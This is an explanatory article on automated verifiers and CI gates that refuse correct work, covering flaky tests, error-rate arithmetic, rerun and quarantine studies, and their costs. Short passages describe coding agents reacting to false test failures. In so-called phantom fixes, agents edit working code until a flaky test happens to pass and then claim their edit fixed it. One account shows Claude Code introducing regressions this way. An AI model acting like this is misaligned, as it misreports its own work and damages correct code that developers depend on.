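# When automated gates refuse correct work: flaky verifiers and the cost of false rejection

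## How an automated gate comes to refuse correct work

An automated gate blocks an output unless it passes a check. The most familiar gates are in continuous integration (CI), the practice of merging code changes often and running a test suite on each one. A change that fails the tests stays out of the shared codebase. Developers of AI agents now use the same kind of gate for work that a language model produces, such as code patches, database queries and customer-service transactions. Gates are meant to keep out defective work, but they also refuse correct work whenever the check fails for some reason other than a defect.

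SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, provides a simple example. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a bug report and edits the code, and the project's tests then decide whether the fix counts. Some of the tests for Requests, a library for sending web requests, post files and login credentials to a public website, httpbin.org, and wait for a reply. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark in sandboxes that blocked network access so that agents could not look up the published fix. A correct patch can then fail because the test waits for a reply until the time limit expires. The benchmark's own reference patch also fails. Liu and colleagues found nine such tasks. Agents solved each of them in runs with network access, but every offline attempt timed out, whatever the patch contained. They removed the nine tasks from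 the scored set because failing them showed nothing about the agent's ability.

### Gate, verifier and the two error rates

The verifier is the test suite, script or model whose result the gate acts on. In the Requests example, the tests are the verifier, and the gate is the rule that a patch gets credit only if they pass. Papers use these terms differently. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a formal treatment of the software that runs agents, uses "gate" for the role and "checker" for a standalone program that fills it. *VReAct* (2026), a design for building verification into agents, uses "gate" for the deterministic check, such as a compiler or a test runner.

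A gate can err in two directions. A false rejection is a refusal of correct work, and its rate β is the share of correct outputs that the gate refuses. A false acceptance lets defective work through, and its rate α is the share of defective outputs that the gate passes. In symbols:

α = P(pass | defective)  
β = P(reject | correct)

Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same letters and argue that neither rate means much without the other. A gate that rejects everything has α = 0 and a gate that accepts everything has β = 0, so a useless gate can have a perfect score on one measure.

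The older terms "false positive" and "false negative" change meaning from paper to paper. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors in the training of language models, counts a pass as the positive result, so a false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. Research on CI tends to count a failure as the positive result, which makes a false rejection a false positive. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), a case study of Google's Chromium browser project, accordingly describes spurious test failures as "false alerts". The same study also reports false positive rates for classifiers that label failures as spurious, where a false positive is a failure that was caused by a real fault but labeled spurious. Readers need to know what a paper counted as positive before they can use its published rates for α or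 β.

### Three sources of false rejection

Random flakiness is the best-known reason a gate refuses correct work. In *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses*, Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues (2022) review 651 academic and practitioner articles and define flaky tests as tests that may pass in some runs and fail in others on the same version of the code. The causes they list include concurrency, network failures, random inputs and timeouts. *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024) attributes about 70% of flaky failures in repeated test runs of SAP HANA, a commercial database, to timeouts. The test code alone often does not reveal flakiness, and *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues for asking how likely a test is to fail in a given execution environment rather than treating flakiness as a fixed property of the code. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*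 (2026), eight of the benchmark's Requests tasks call httpbin.org by default, and that site can return a temporary server error under heavy load, so the same patch can pass one run and fail another when the network is open.

A state-dependent verdict changes because of the environment or what earlier runs left behind. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (2026), a developer's first-hand account of one night's work on a social app for concert-goers, describes an example. Many of the app's tests shared a single fictional user. The setup for one test added a record of this user attending a show. Another test, which checked show recaps, expected its show to have exactly one attendee, and it began to fail because the shared data now held one too many. The recap feature worked, and the failure blocked pull requests (proposed code changes) that had nothing to do with recaps. Agents had written nearly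 all of this test suite in separate sessions, each reusing whatever data already existed. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a similar problem on an agent platform, where 21 events left over from earlier activity survived six invocations of one task and made it impossible for a correct component to pass.

A consistently wrong verifier refuses the same correct output every time. Liu and colleagues excluded three further SWE-bench tasks because the recorded test names did not match the names in the test log. A grader that cannot find the test it looks for cannot award a pass, however good the patch. Such faults can account for most of the false rejections in a collection of verifiers. *VerifierBench* (2026) evaluated checking programs written by language models, and found that those which rejected every test case for their task, correct or incorrect, produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's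 false rejections. Making a check deterministic does not prevent this. *VReAct* notes that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness" when discussing bad work that a fixed rule lets through, but a fixed rule can just as reliably reject good work.

The obvious way to diagnose a flaky rejection is to rerun the verifier on the unchanged output. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) describes reruns as the standard practice for sorting test failures. If a test fails and then passes on the same version, the failure was flaky. This works well for random flakiness. If a flaky test passes with probability q on any run, the chance that it passes at least once in n reruns is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) uses this calculation to decide how many reruns are enough. A test that passes half the time needs five reruns to exceed 95%, while one that fails once in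 a thousand runs will almost certainly pass on the next attempt.

A rerun exposes a state-dependent verdict only if the state changes between runs. The recap test fails every time it runs against the same shared data but passes with fresh data. The offline Requests tests behave the same way. Liu and colleagues identified them by comparing runs with and without network access, and rerunning them inside the closed sandbox would not have exposed the problem. They kept a task that timed out in both settings because they considered a slow test a property of the task. Rerunning a consistently wrong verifier won't reveal the error, so someone has to test it on work already known to be correct or read the check.

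Only random flakiness and state-dependent verdicts are flakiness in the strict sense, because in both the verdict on the same output can change under conditions meant to be identical. A consistently wrong verifier is stable, but it belongs in the same discussion because the gate's user sees the same red result in all three cases and has to work out what to do about it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes roughly the same distinction, between whether the verifier ran reliably against the intended output and whether its judgment separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. A verifier can do well on either and badly on the other.

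A pass on rerun shows only that the verdict is unstable, and the code may still be faulty. In *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), which is based on interviews with practitioners, one participant went back to a test after a customer complaint, ran it many times and reproduced a real, intermittent bug in the product.

### How small error rates add up

Most gates require many checks to pass together, and this is where tolerable individual error rates become a problem. Suppose that a correct output faces n independent checks and that each fails falsely with probability p. One check passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The gate therefore blocks the correct output with probability

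β = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 checks has a false failure rate p of 0.1%, the gate blocks about 18% of correct outputs (β). With 1,000 such checks, it would block 63%. Raising p to 1% with 200 checks would block 87%.

People are tempted to add checks because an extra condition can only make it harder for defective work to pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a language model judge to a deterministic check, and requiring both to approve, can increase false rejections but not false acceptances. Whoever adds a check usually has a defect in mind that it will catch. The correct work it refuses is spread across all later outputs and is much harder to notice.

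It is also hard to trace. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) applies the same formula to finding flaky tests in Qiskit Terra, a quantum-computing library, where n is the number of times one test is run. In a thousand reruns, a test that fails once in a thousand runs has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while a test that fails once in ten thousand has a chance below 10%. So a suite can block a noticeable share of correct work even though nearly every test in it looks reliable after any practical number of reruns.

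The formula assumes that checks fail independently, but real failures often occur together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 test-suite runs from each of 24 Java projects, with 810 flaky tests among them, and grouped the tests by how often they failed in the same runs. Three quarters of the flaky tests belonged to a cluster, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. The main causes were intermittent networking problems and unstable external dependencies. Clustering lowers β for a given p because the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer runs. If the 200 checks above fell into 15 groups, and the checks in each group always failed together, β would be about 1.5%. Without any assumption about dependence, β could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, so the formula's 18% is near the top of the range. However, an outage that fails a dozen tests will probably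 fail them again on an immediate rerun, and it will also affect every other change going through the gate at the time.

Checks can also share a fault in their inputs. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. The paper notes that the agent's two successive gates read the same business definitions and database catalogue, so both can miss an error in a definition. Presumably such an error could also make both gates refuse a correct query.

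### What a rejection means

β gives the chance that the gate refuses an output, given that the output is correct. Someone looking at a red result needs the reverse, the chance that the output is correct given that the gate refused it. Bayes' rule connects the two. Let c be the share of submitted outputs that are correct:

P(correct | rejected) = βc / [βc + (1 − α)(1 − c)]

Take c = 80%, β = 18% and α = 5%, so that the gate catches 95% of defective outputs. For 1,000 outputs the counts are:

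| | Gate refuses | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 144 | 656 | 800 |
| Defective | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 334 | 666 | 1,000 |

Of the 334 rejected outputs, 144 (about 43%) are correct. The gate performs well by the usual standard, since it lets through only 10 defective outputs, but an output it rejects is only somewhat more likely to be defective than correct.

The result depends heavily on c. If half of the outputs were correct, 16% of rejections would fall on correct work, but if 95% were correct, 78% would. So as the agent improves, a gate with the same α and β becomes a worse guide to what needs repair.

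Measured counts show the same dependence. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares a verifier's rejections with the true outcomes of 229 agent runs on retail tasks. The verifier rejected 16 of 92 correct runs and 83 of 137 invalid ones. Its β was 17%, almost the same as in the worked example, but only 16 of its 99 rejections (16%) were of correct runs, largely because most of the runs were invalid. If 80% of the runs had been correct, the same error rates would have meant that 53% of rejections were of correct runs.

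Large companies seem to have long worked under these conditions. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cites an older finding from Google that 84% of transitions from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Some of those failures may have been correct rejections, since a flaky test can also fail for a good reason. In the Chromium study, methods that judged whole tests to be flaky, instead of judging each failure, dismissed 76.2% of the failures that real faults had caused.

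### Why an agent is more exposed than a person

A developer who sees an unrelated test fail can often guess that the change is not to blame, perhaps because the test also failed last week or a colleague mentioned trouble with the test server. The developer then reruns the test. tianpan.co's *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that a coding agent usually lacks this background, so it may treat the failure as real and act on it immediately. In what the post calls a phantom fix, the agent keeps editing working code until the flaky test happens to pass, then concludes that its last edit fixed the problem. In a false revert, it abandons a correct change for a different and possibly worse one.

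The post describes a mechanism and does not measure how often it occurs, but the developer of the concert app saw much the same loop. An agent would investigate a failure, patch the visible symptom and run CI again. Then another pull request would fail for the same reason, and another agent would start work on it. The developer remarks that a person gives up after a few expensive reruns. Such loops can turn one wrong verdict into several unnecessary changes.

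Practitioners in the interview study pointed out that scepticism also causes mistakes, because people who get used to ignoring flaky failures also ignore real ones. An agent can be less credulous if it can rerun a test, or see whether the test already fails without its change, because it then has some of the evidence a developer would use. A bare pass or fail gives it very little evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a file that will not parse. The agent should repair the file if it wrote it, but should leave its own work alone if the file is part of the checker, and the error can be byte-for-byte identical in both cases. Their gates return a third verdict when the checker itself is broken.

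## Rerunning failed builds on GitHub Actions and OpenStack

When a developer submits a change, a CI server compiles and tests it in a run called a build. A failed build normally blocks the change until someone edits the code or reruns the build.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, lets developers rerun a build within 30 days of its first run. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) collected about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. A build contains one or more jobs, such as compiling the code or testing it on one operating system. Ge and Zhang call a job flaky if it both succeeded and failed on the same code, and a build flaky if it contains at least one flaky job.

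Ge and Zhang report that 3.2% of builds (155,488) had a rerun and that 67.73% of rerun builds were flaky, but the second figure excludes most of those 155,488 builds. GitHub holds back builds from first-time contributors until a maintainer approves them, and it records the approved run as a second attempt. Ge and Zhang set aside these 102,878 builds before looking for flakiness. That left 52,610 builds (1.1% of all builds) that someone had chosen to rerun, and 35,634 of them were flaky. Just over half of the projects (1,005) had at least one flaky build.

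### What the 67.73% measures

Developers mostly rerun a build when they suspect that the failure has nothing to do with their change. The 67.73% therefore measures how often that suspicion was right, and is weak evidence about builds in general. Flaky builds make up 0.73% of all builds. Multiplying 67.73% by 3.2% would give 2.2%, about three times too high, because the 3.2% still includes the approvals.

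In *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI*, Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) monitored Travis CI, then one of the largest CI services, for ten weeks in late 2019. Developers restarted 1.72% of builds, and 46.77% of the restarted builds changed their result. The comparison with GitHub Actions depends on the base. Changed results were much less common among restarted builds than the 67.73% on GitHub Actions, but slightly more common as a share of all builds, at 0.80%. The definitions differ a little, and Travis CI overwrote the first result at each restart, so Durieux and colleagues had to record it beforehand and missed some quick restarts.

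The 0.73% is also a minimum, because a developer who responds to a false failure by editing the code or giving up leaves no rerun to count. Others stop rerunning too early. Developers reran at least 14,000 of the 16,976 apparently stable builds only once, yet 10,406 of the flaky builds (29%) needed more than one rerun before the result changed.

For a gate, the share of *failures* that are flaky is more useful. Ge and Zhang estimated it for ten randomly chosen projects by rerunning failed jobs up to ten times, unless a developer's rerun had already passed. The share ranged from 1.19% to 31.73%. Across all ten projects, 4,193 of 61,350 failed jobs were flaky, or 6.8%. When Ge and Zhang read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed every time, they found four more flaky ones. If that 8% held for all the remaining failures, it would add about 4,600 flaky jobs and roughly double the total, but a sample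 of 50 is too small for a reliable estimate. None of these figures is β, because nobody knows how many of the submitted changes were correct.

Ge and Zhang sorted the flaky failures into 15 categories by matching error messages in the logs, then examined samples from the categories other than flaky tests.

| Category | Share of flaky failures | Causes in the sampled cases | What cleared the failure |
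|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky tests | 65.0% | Not sampled | Not sampled |
| Network issues | 15.8% | Timeouts, dropped connections | Rerun |
| Dependency resolution | 6.3% | Network trouble, library missing from its server | Rerun, or uploading the library |
| External environment | 4.7% | Missing labels, expired credentials, leftover files | Mostly a change to the settings or files |
| Unavailable API service | 1.2% | Too many requests to an outside service | Rerun after the quota recovered |
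| Ten other categories | About 7% | Corrupted caches, exhausted memory, concurrency and others | Varied |

"Flaky" is a poor description of the external-environment failures. In 16 of the 35 sampled cases, the build had broken a project rule, for example because a pull request lacked a required label. The check worked as intended and passed once someone added the label. Only two of the 35 builds passed after a rerun with no other change.

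### Rechecks in OpenStack

OpenStack is an open-source cloud computing platform whose developers can repeat a build by commenting "recheck" on a proposed change. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 66,932 code reviews from four OpenStack projects between 2012 and 2022. Developers invoked a recheck in 55% of the reviews, and 42% of rechecks changed the outcome.

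The 55% covers only the 41,868 reviews with a failed build. Someone asked for a recheck in 23,086 of these, which is 34% of all reviews. A review usually goes through several versions of the change, called patch sets. Maipradit and colleagues found 36,783 patch sets that someone had rechecked after a failure, and the 42% is the share of these that ended with a passing build. Since developers rechecked only about a quarter of failing patch sets, roughly 11% of all failing patch sets eventually passed without an edit.

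The other 58% of rechecked patch sets did not end with a pass. In one review the author rechecked a patch twice, waited more than six extra hours and then abandoned it. OpenStack's testing guidelines tell contributors not to recheck just to see whether a patch fails again, because test machines are scarce. Maipradit and colleagues count a recheck as justified only if the first one succeeds, arguing that a developer could have avoided the later ones by finding the cause. This seems a little harsh, because a random failure can happen twice and the developer can't know in advance whether a failure is random.

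Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, studied 649 OpenStack projects over a later year, from June 2023 to June 2024. They found 29,911 builds that failed on a patch set that also had a passing build. These flaky builds added 1,156 days of build time, an average of 0.93 hours each.

OpenStack projects share many of their test jobs, so an unstable job can block changes in projects whose developers did not write it. Jobs that were flaky in more than one project made up 22% of flaky jobs but produced 61% of flaky builds. The test that failed most often checks that a storage volume stays attached to a virtual machine in rescue mode. It failed 201 times and affected at least 14 projects, and a bug report attributes the problem to a suspected change in Libvirt, an outside library for managing virtual machines. Xiao and colleagues also report that this shared flakiness had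 affected 55% of the projects using OpenStack's main CI system, a figure separate from the recheck figure.

Google's figure of 84% for pass-to-fail transitions that involve a flaky test dates from 2016. Xiao and colleagues take it to mean that five out of six such failures were false alarms. But counting transitions overrepresents flaky tests, because a real regression produces one transition and then keeps failing until someone fixes it, while a flaky test produces a new transition every time it goes from passing to failing. The figure also describes Google's systems a decade ago, so it should not be used as a current rate for anyone.

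### Accepting a change if any run passes

Some gates rerun failures automatically, as Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2021) describe for Chromium in *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts*. When a test fails, the system reruns it two to five times, and a single pass stops that test from blocking the build. A developer who keeps typing "recheck" applies much the same rule by hand. Under this rule, 81% of the failures in 2,000 Chromium builds from early 2021 were false alerts.

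Let k be the total number of runs, including the first. The gate now refuses a correct output only if all k runs fail. If the runs are independent, the new rate of false rejection is

β_k = β^k

A defective output stays out only if every run catches it. Each run does so with probability 1 − α, so the new rate of false acceptance is

α_k = 1 − (1 − α)^k

With the earlier example of β = 18% and α = 5%, the rates change as follows. The last column is for a defect that makes the tests fail only half the time, such as a timing error that depends on which of two processes finishes first.

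| Runs allowed (k) | Correct outputs refused | Defective outputs passed | Half-the-time defect passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 9.8% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 14.3% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 22.6% | 96.9% |

Of the same 1,000 outputs, 800 are correct. Allowing three runs cuts wrongly refused outputs from 144 to about 5 and raises the number of defective outputs that pass from 10 to about 29. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an escaped defect does. On average it probably is for most projects, but the average doesn't show the intermittent defect in the last column. That defect nearly always passes when three runs are allowed, and it looks exactly like a flaky test to whoever is watching the gate.

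One OpenStack project maintainer told Xiao and colleagues that there had been "far too many cases" of nondeterministic bugs entering projects because contributors kept rechecking until the tests happened to pass. Some of these bugs reached users. OpenStack makes this harder than a rule requiring only one pass would, since a change has to pass once after upload and again just before merging. If both stages run the relevant test, a defect that fails it half the time has a 25% chance of getting through both. With three attempts at the two stages, that chance rises to 58%.

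The two formulas treat all correct outputs as equally likely to fail, and all defective ones as equally likely to pass. Real outputs differ, so reruns lower β less and raise α less than the formulas predict. Suppose that 3 of the 18 percentage points in β come from a consistently wrong check. Those outputs fail every time, so three runs leave β at about 3.4% instead of 0.6%. Suppose also that α is 5% because the test suite has no test for one defect in twenty. Those defects pass every run and the others fail every run, so α stays at 5% after any number of reruns. If instead a tenth of defects each have a 50% chance of showing up in a run, and the suite always catches the rest, α starts at the same 5% and rises to 8.75% after three runs. The formulas therefore give the best case for β after three runs, 0.6%, and the worst case for α, 14.3%.

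Rerunning only the failed checks blocks less correct work than rerunning the whole suite. In the earlier example, 200 checks that each fail falsely once in a thousand runs block 18% of correct outputs. Running the whole suite a second time reduces that to about 3%, because a different check may fail on the second run. Rerunning only the check that failed reduces it to about 0.02%, because the same check has to fail twice. GitHub Actions lets developers rerun specific jobs, and Maipradit and colleagues suggest a similar option for OpenStack. This also makes the gate somewhat more lenient with defects, because a change can pass each check at least once without ever passing all of them in the same run.

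### Failures that outlast a rerun

β^k also requires that whatever broke the first run has gone by the second. The clustered failures that Parry and colleagues found give some reason to doubt this. They grouped flaky tests using the Jaccard distance, which compares the set of runs in which one test failed, A, with the set in which another failed, B:

J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 if the two tests always fail together and 1 if they never do. Three quarters of the flaky tests fell into clusters. The average cluster had 13.5 tests, partly because one had 113. In Apache Ambari, a tool for managing computer clusters, two login tests failed in the same 8 of 10,000 runs, each time because of a refused connection. Networking problems caused 25 of the 45 clusters, and unstable external dependencies caused 14.

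This shows that tests fail together within a run, but not that a second run would also fail. The data could hardly show that, because the machine rebooted and cleared its temporary files between runs. The causes of the failures are better evidence that a second run could fail too, because a network fault or a broken outside service can easily last longer than the few minutes before a rerun.

Xiao and colleagues have more direct evidence. They investigated 110 tests that were flaky in some OpenStack projects and stable in others, and traced the flakiness of 98 to temporary events, such as a server outage or a briefly unavailable resource. The jobs failed more often during the period of flakiness than before or after it. Part of that difference comes from the method, which defines the period as beginning and ending with a flaky failure, but the result is consistent with failures clustering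 in time.

A small change to the formula shows how much bunching matters. Let r be the probability that a rerun of a correct output fails, given that all earlier runs failed. Then

β_k = β × r^(k−1)

If runs fail independently, r = β, which gives the 0.6% above. The value is probably higher on GitHub, because 29% of flaky builds needed more than one rerun. With three runs, the gate refuses 1.5% of correct outputs if r = 29%, 4.5% if r = 50%, and the full 18% during an outage that outlasts every rerun. The 29% is only a rough guide because it leaves out builds that would have passed if someone had tried again, and it doesn't separate failures that bunch together from tests that simply fail often.

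Waiting before a rerun should lower r when the cause is a temporary outage. Maipradit and colleagues suggest enforcing delays between repeated rechecks, mainly to save computing time, but delays might also make the reruns more informative. They would not help with a state-dependent verdict if the leftover files that caused it are still there an hour later.

### Quarantining a flaky test

A project can also quarantine a flaky test. The test still runs and reports its result, but a failure no longer blocks the change. OpenStack's "non-voting" tests work this way.

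Quarantining a flaky test prevents every false rejection it causes, including those that a rerun cannot clear. But the test can then no longer block a real defect, even one that makes it fail every time. Rerunning the test still blocks those defects and misses only some of the intermittent ones.

Suppose that one of the 200 checks fails falsely 5% of the time, and each of the other 199 does so 0.1% of the time. The gate then rejects about 22% of correct outputs. Quarantining the bad check lowers this to about 18%. So does running that check up to three times and accepting any pass, because it then fails falsely only about once in 8,000 times. For a randomly flaky test, reruns therefore reduce false rejections nearly as much as quarantine does, and they still block defects that the test catches reliably. Quarantine makes more sense for a test that is consistently wrong or too slow to rerun.

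*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* reports that flaky tests revealed more than a third of all regression faults in Chromium. Stable tests may have caught some of the same faults, so this figure doesn't directly measure what a project would miss by quarantining its flaky tests. But a project that quarantines all of them could lose some of its most productive tests.

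Quarantine does not end the reruns either. Maipradit and colleagues found recheck requests on 2,307 patch sets that had only passing builds. More than half of the passing builds with a recheck included failing non-voting tests, so some developers apparently reran builds to clear failures that could not block the change.

### Detecting flaky tests without rerunning them

Recognising flaky tests from their source code would take fewer resources than rerunning builds. Researchers have published several tools that they say do this with great accuracy, but *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* finds that much of the tools' success came from how researchers evaluated them.

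The 2026 study reproduced three detectors built on CodeBERT, a language model trained on source code. Two of them, Flakify and FlakyQ, had published F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.93. F1 combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The evaluation code had failed to reset the model between rounds, so the model had already been trained on some of the tests it was evaluated on. Fixing this lowered both scores to 0.88. When the researchers then kept whole projects out of the training data, both fell to 0.80, the same score as labeling every test flaky.

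The benchmark's second weakness was that its "non-flaky" examples were repaired versions of flaky tests, so a model could learn to recognise repairs. The researchers therefore kept flaky tests that developers had confirmed and replaced the non-flaky ones with tests that gave the same result in 500 runs. Two retrained detectors found only 2% and 12% of the flaky tests in projects they had not been trained on. The same detectors found 261 of 263 flaky tests in FlakeBench, a curated benchmark limited to types of flakiness that tend to be visible in the code. Code is therefore sometimes enough to identify flaky tests, but a project cannot assume that its own are of those types.

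Adding logs only partly helps in finding why a test is flaky. The researchers collected 86 flaky tests of whole web applications. Each test had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. Using the test code and the CI log, they identified a cause for 36. One test waited for prices from a live trading application, and it failed 44 times and passed 3 times on the same version. No one could have learned from the test's code alone that the price feed was slow. A single researcher assigned the causes and recorded "unknown" when in doubt, so another reader might have explained a few more.

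*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* concludes that tools should judge individual failures instead of tests. Haben and colleagues had already built such a classifier for Chromium, using stack traces, run times and similar evidence, and its results agreed very closely with those of reruns. But they split the failures at random into training and test data. Because the same Chromium tests fail repeatedly, failures of one test could appear in both sets, making the task easier than it would be in practice. Reruns are also an imperfect standard, because a pass proves that a test is flaky, but a flaky test can fail every rerun and look like a genuine failure.

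Ge and Zhang trained their own classifier on past builds and tested it on later ones, which is closer to how a project would use it. The classifier combines build logs with information about the code change, the project and the developer. Its best version reached an average F1 of 0.80 across the ten projects, against 0.67 for an earlier method. It found 91% of the flaky failures, but 27% of the failures it flagged as flaky were labelled genuine, so a gate that waived every flagged failure would waive those too. Some of them would be flaky failures that ten reruns had missed. In most projects, the feature most closely associated with flakiness was a score for how reliable the developer's recent changes had been, which reflects who submitted the change more than what went wrong in the build.

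## What a flaky failure costs a developer and a coding agent

Whether a project should rerun, repair or quarantine a flaky test depends on what each false failure costs. *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration* (Leinen, Elsner and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers spend 1.28% of their time repairing flaky tests, at a cost of $2,250 a month. Parry and colleagues quote both figures in their study of clustered failures. The figures come from a case study of a single commercial product at CQSE, a Munich software company where three of the paper's six authors work. The product has about 30 developers and roughly a million lines of code.

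The cost of $2,250 a month corresponds to the average share from 2018 to 2022, which was 1.04%, not to 1.28%. The 1.28% is the share for 2021, the highest of those five years. Developers booked 877 hours of repairs over the 60 months, or about 15 hours a month. Leinen and colleagues priced these hours at an assumed $150 each because they could not disclose CQSE's real rate.

Repairs also make up less than half of the total, which Leinen and colleagues put at $5,171 a month.

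| Cost | How Leinen and colleagues counted it | Per month | Share of developer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reruns | 66,375 reruns in six months of test logs | $3 | None |
| Investigating failures | 2,718 failed builds at 2 min 16 s each, plus restarted jobs | $2,558 | 1.11% |
| Repairing flaky tests | Hours booked on repair tickets over five years | $2,250 | 1.04% |
| Building a tool to track flaky tests | 78 hours booked over 33 months | $360 | 0.14% |

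The study's headline figure of "at least 2.5%" of developer time uses the 2021 peak for repairs. With the five-year average, the total is 2.3%.

### How CQSE's figures were counted

The study covers only user interface tests, which operate the product through its web pages and are the most prone to flakiness. CQSE automatically reran each failed interface test once. If it failed again, the build failed and someone had to investigate.

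The investigation figure depends on a small sample. Each week, one developer is assigned to label failed builds on the main and release branches with a cause. These developers booked 25 hours and 52 minutes for 686 failures, an average of 2 minutes and 16 seconds, or $5.67, per failure. Leinen and colleagues applied that average to all 2,718 builds in which an interface test failed, including builds of unfinished work for which nobody recorded the time.

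This average overstates the cost in one way, because it includes genuine failures. Among the labelled builds, interface tests had caused 96 flaky failures and 51 genuine ones, so about a third of the investigation would have been necessary anyway. But it understates the cost in two other ways, because it includes compilation errors and network trouble, which developers can recognise quickly, and leaves out the time they need to get back into interrupted work. CQSE's developers thought 2 minutes and 16 seconds was plausible or too low. Leinen and colleagues cite an older Microsoft figure of $9.60 per investigated failure, which is of the same order of magnitude.

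Some of the repair work improved the product. Three quarters of the repairs changed only the test, but the others took longer, and nearly half of the repair time went to tickets that changed the product's own code.

The study's omissions probably matter more than these errors. It left out 110 flaky failures caused by tests outside the user interface on the main and release branches, more than the 96 it priced. Leinen and colleagues set the cost of delay and of escaped bugs to zero because CQSE's developers considered both negligible. They also assigned no cost to lost trust, although *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* reports that accumulated flaky tests break developers' trust in the whole suite. If developers then ignore a genuine failure and a bug escapes, the CQSE total excludes that cost too.

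Still, an automatic rerun of one test cost 0.02 cents, about 24,000 times less than an investigation. CQSE then raised the limit from one rerun to five. Over the next five months, 449 of 9,417 builds (4.8%) needed more than one rerun to pass. At the average investigation time, the new rule saved about 17 hours, or $2,500. Even five times as many reruns as before would have cost only about $13 a month.

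In the same data, flaky failures persist more than a simple model predicts. Leinen and colleagues had calculated that about 5% of builds with a flaky failure would still fail after one rerun, assuming failures were independent. In the later period, 12% did. The two periods differ, so this is not a strict test of the model, but one would expect a higher rate if some causes outlast the first rerun.

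### Claude Code and the flaky tests

A coding agent can spend much longer than two minutes on a false failure. In *Your CI Pipeline Wasn't Built for This*, Danjou describes watching Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hit a flaky integration test. The agent attributed the failure to its change and added an unnecessary error handler. A different flaky test failed in the next CI run, and the agent tried to fix that too. After four iterations it had introduced two regressions, used 40 minutes of compute and found no real bug. Danjou stopped the session and reran the build, which passed the first time.

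This is a single anecdote without a transcript. Danjou also works at Mergify, which sells continuous-integration tools and would benefit if readers decided they needed better ones. But the account matches the phantom fixes that tianpan.co describes.

Danjou estimates that flaky tests cause about 15% of failures on Mergify's pull requests, so an agent that treated every test failure there as genuine would usually be right. It would nearly always be wrong on Mergify's main branch, where roughly 90% of failures disappear on a retry.

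At the rate CQSE paid for its test machines, the 40 minutes of compute would have cost about 3 cents, plus the model's own usage. The two regressions could have cost far more. Danjou was watching the session, but an unattended agent might have submitted them as soon as the flaky tests happened to pass.

### Experiments with misleading test feedback

Measuring how often agents behave like this would require giving the same agents the same tasks with and without flaky CI failures. Published experiments of that kind are hard to find. The closest is *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which compared correct tests with faulty ones on small programming problems.

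Each of four models wrote a program for every problem and then ten tests for it. If the program failed any test, the model had to revise it. In one condition the tests were the benchmark's own correct ones, and in the other they were the model's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as follows on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, after one round of revision:

| What the model learned about a failure | Correct tests | Its own tests |
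|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Only that the program was wrong | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| The failing input, expected output and actual output | 97.0% | 87.2% |

The number of correct programs fell from 155 (94.5%) to 143 (87.2%), so the model must have broken at least 12 programs that had worked. It broke them because some of its tests were wrong. About 89% of the tests' expected outputs were right, but only 57% of the ten-test suites had all ten right, so about 71 suites would reject a correct program. Most of the programs that these suites rejected still worked afterwards, but the model broke at least about one in six.

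False feedback did more harm when it was more detailed. A model told only that its program is wrong may check the program and leave it unchanged, whereas a wrong expected output gives the model a specific result to edit towards. Chen and colleagues also tried showing the model only how the program's variables changed as it ran, without the verdict or the expected output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 93.9%, so most of the drop in its score disappeared.

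Faulty tests could still help when the initial programs were worse. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.3% after one round of pass-or-fail feedback from its own tests. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from the easier problems to the larger share of rejected programs that really were wrong. Bayes' rule predicts that this share rises as c, the share of correct outputs, falls.

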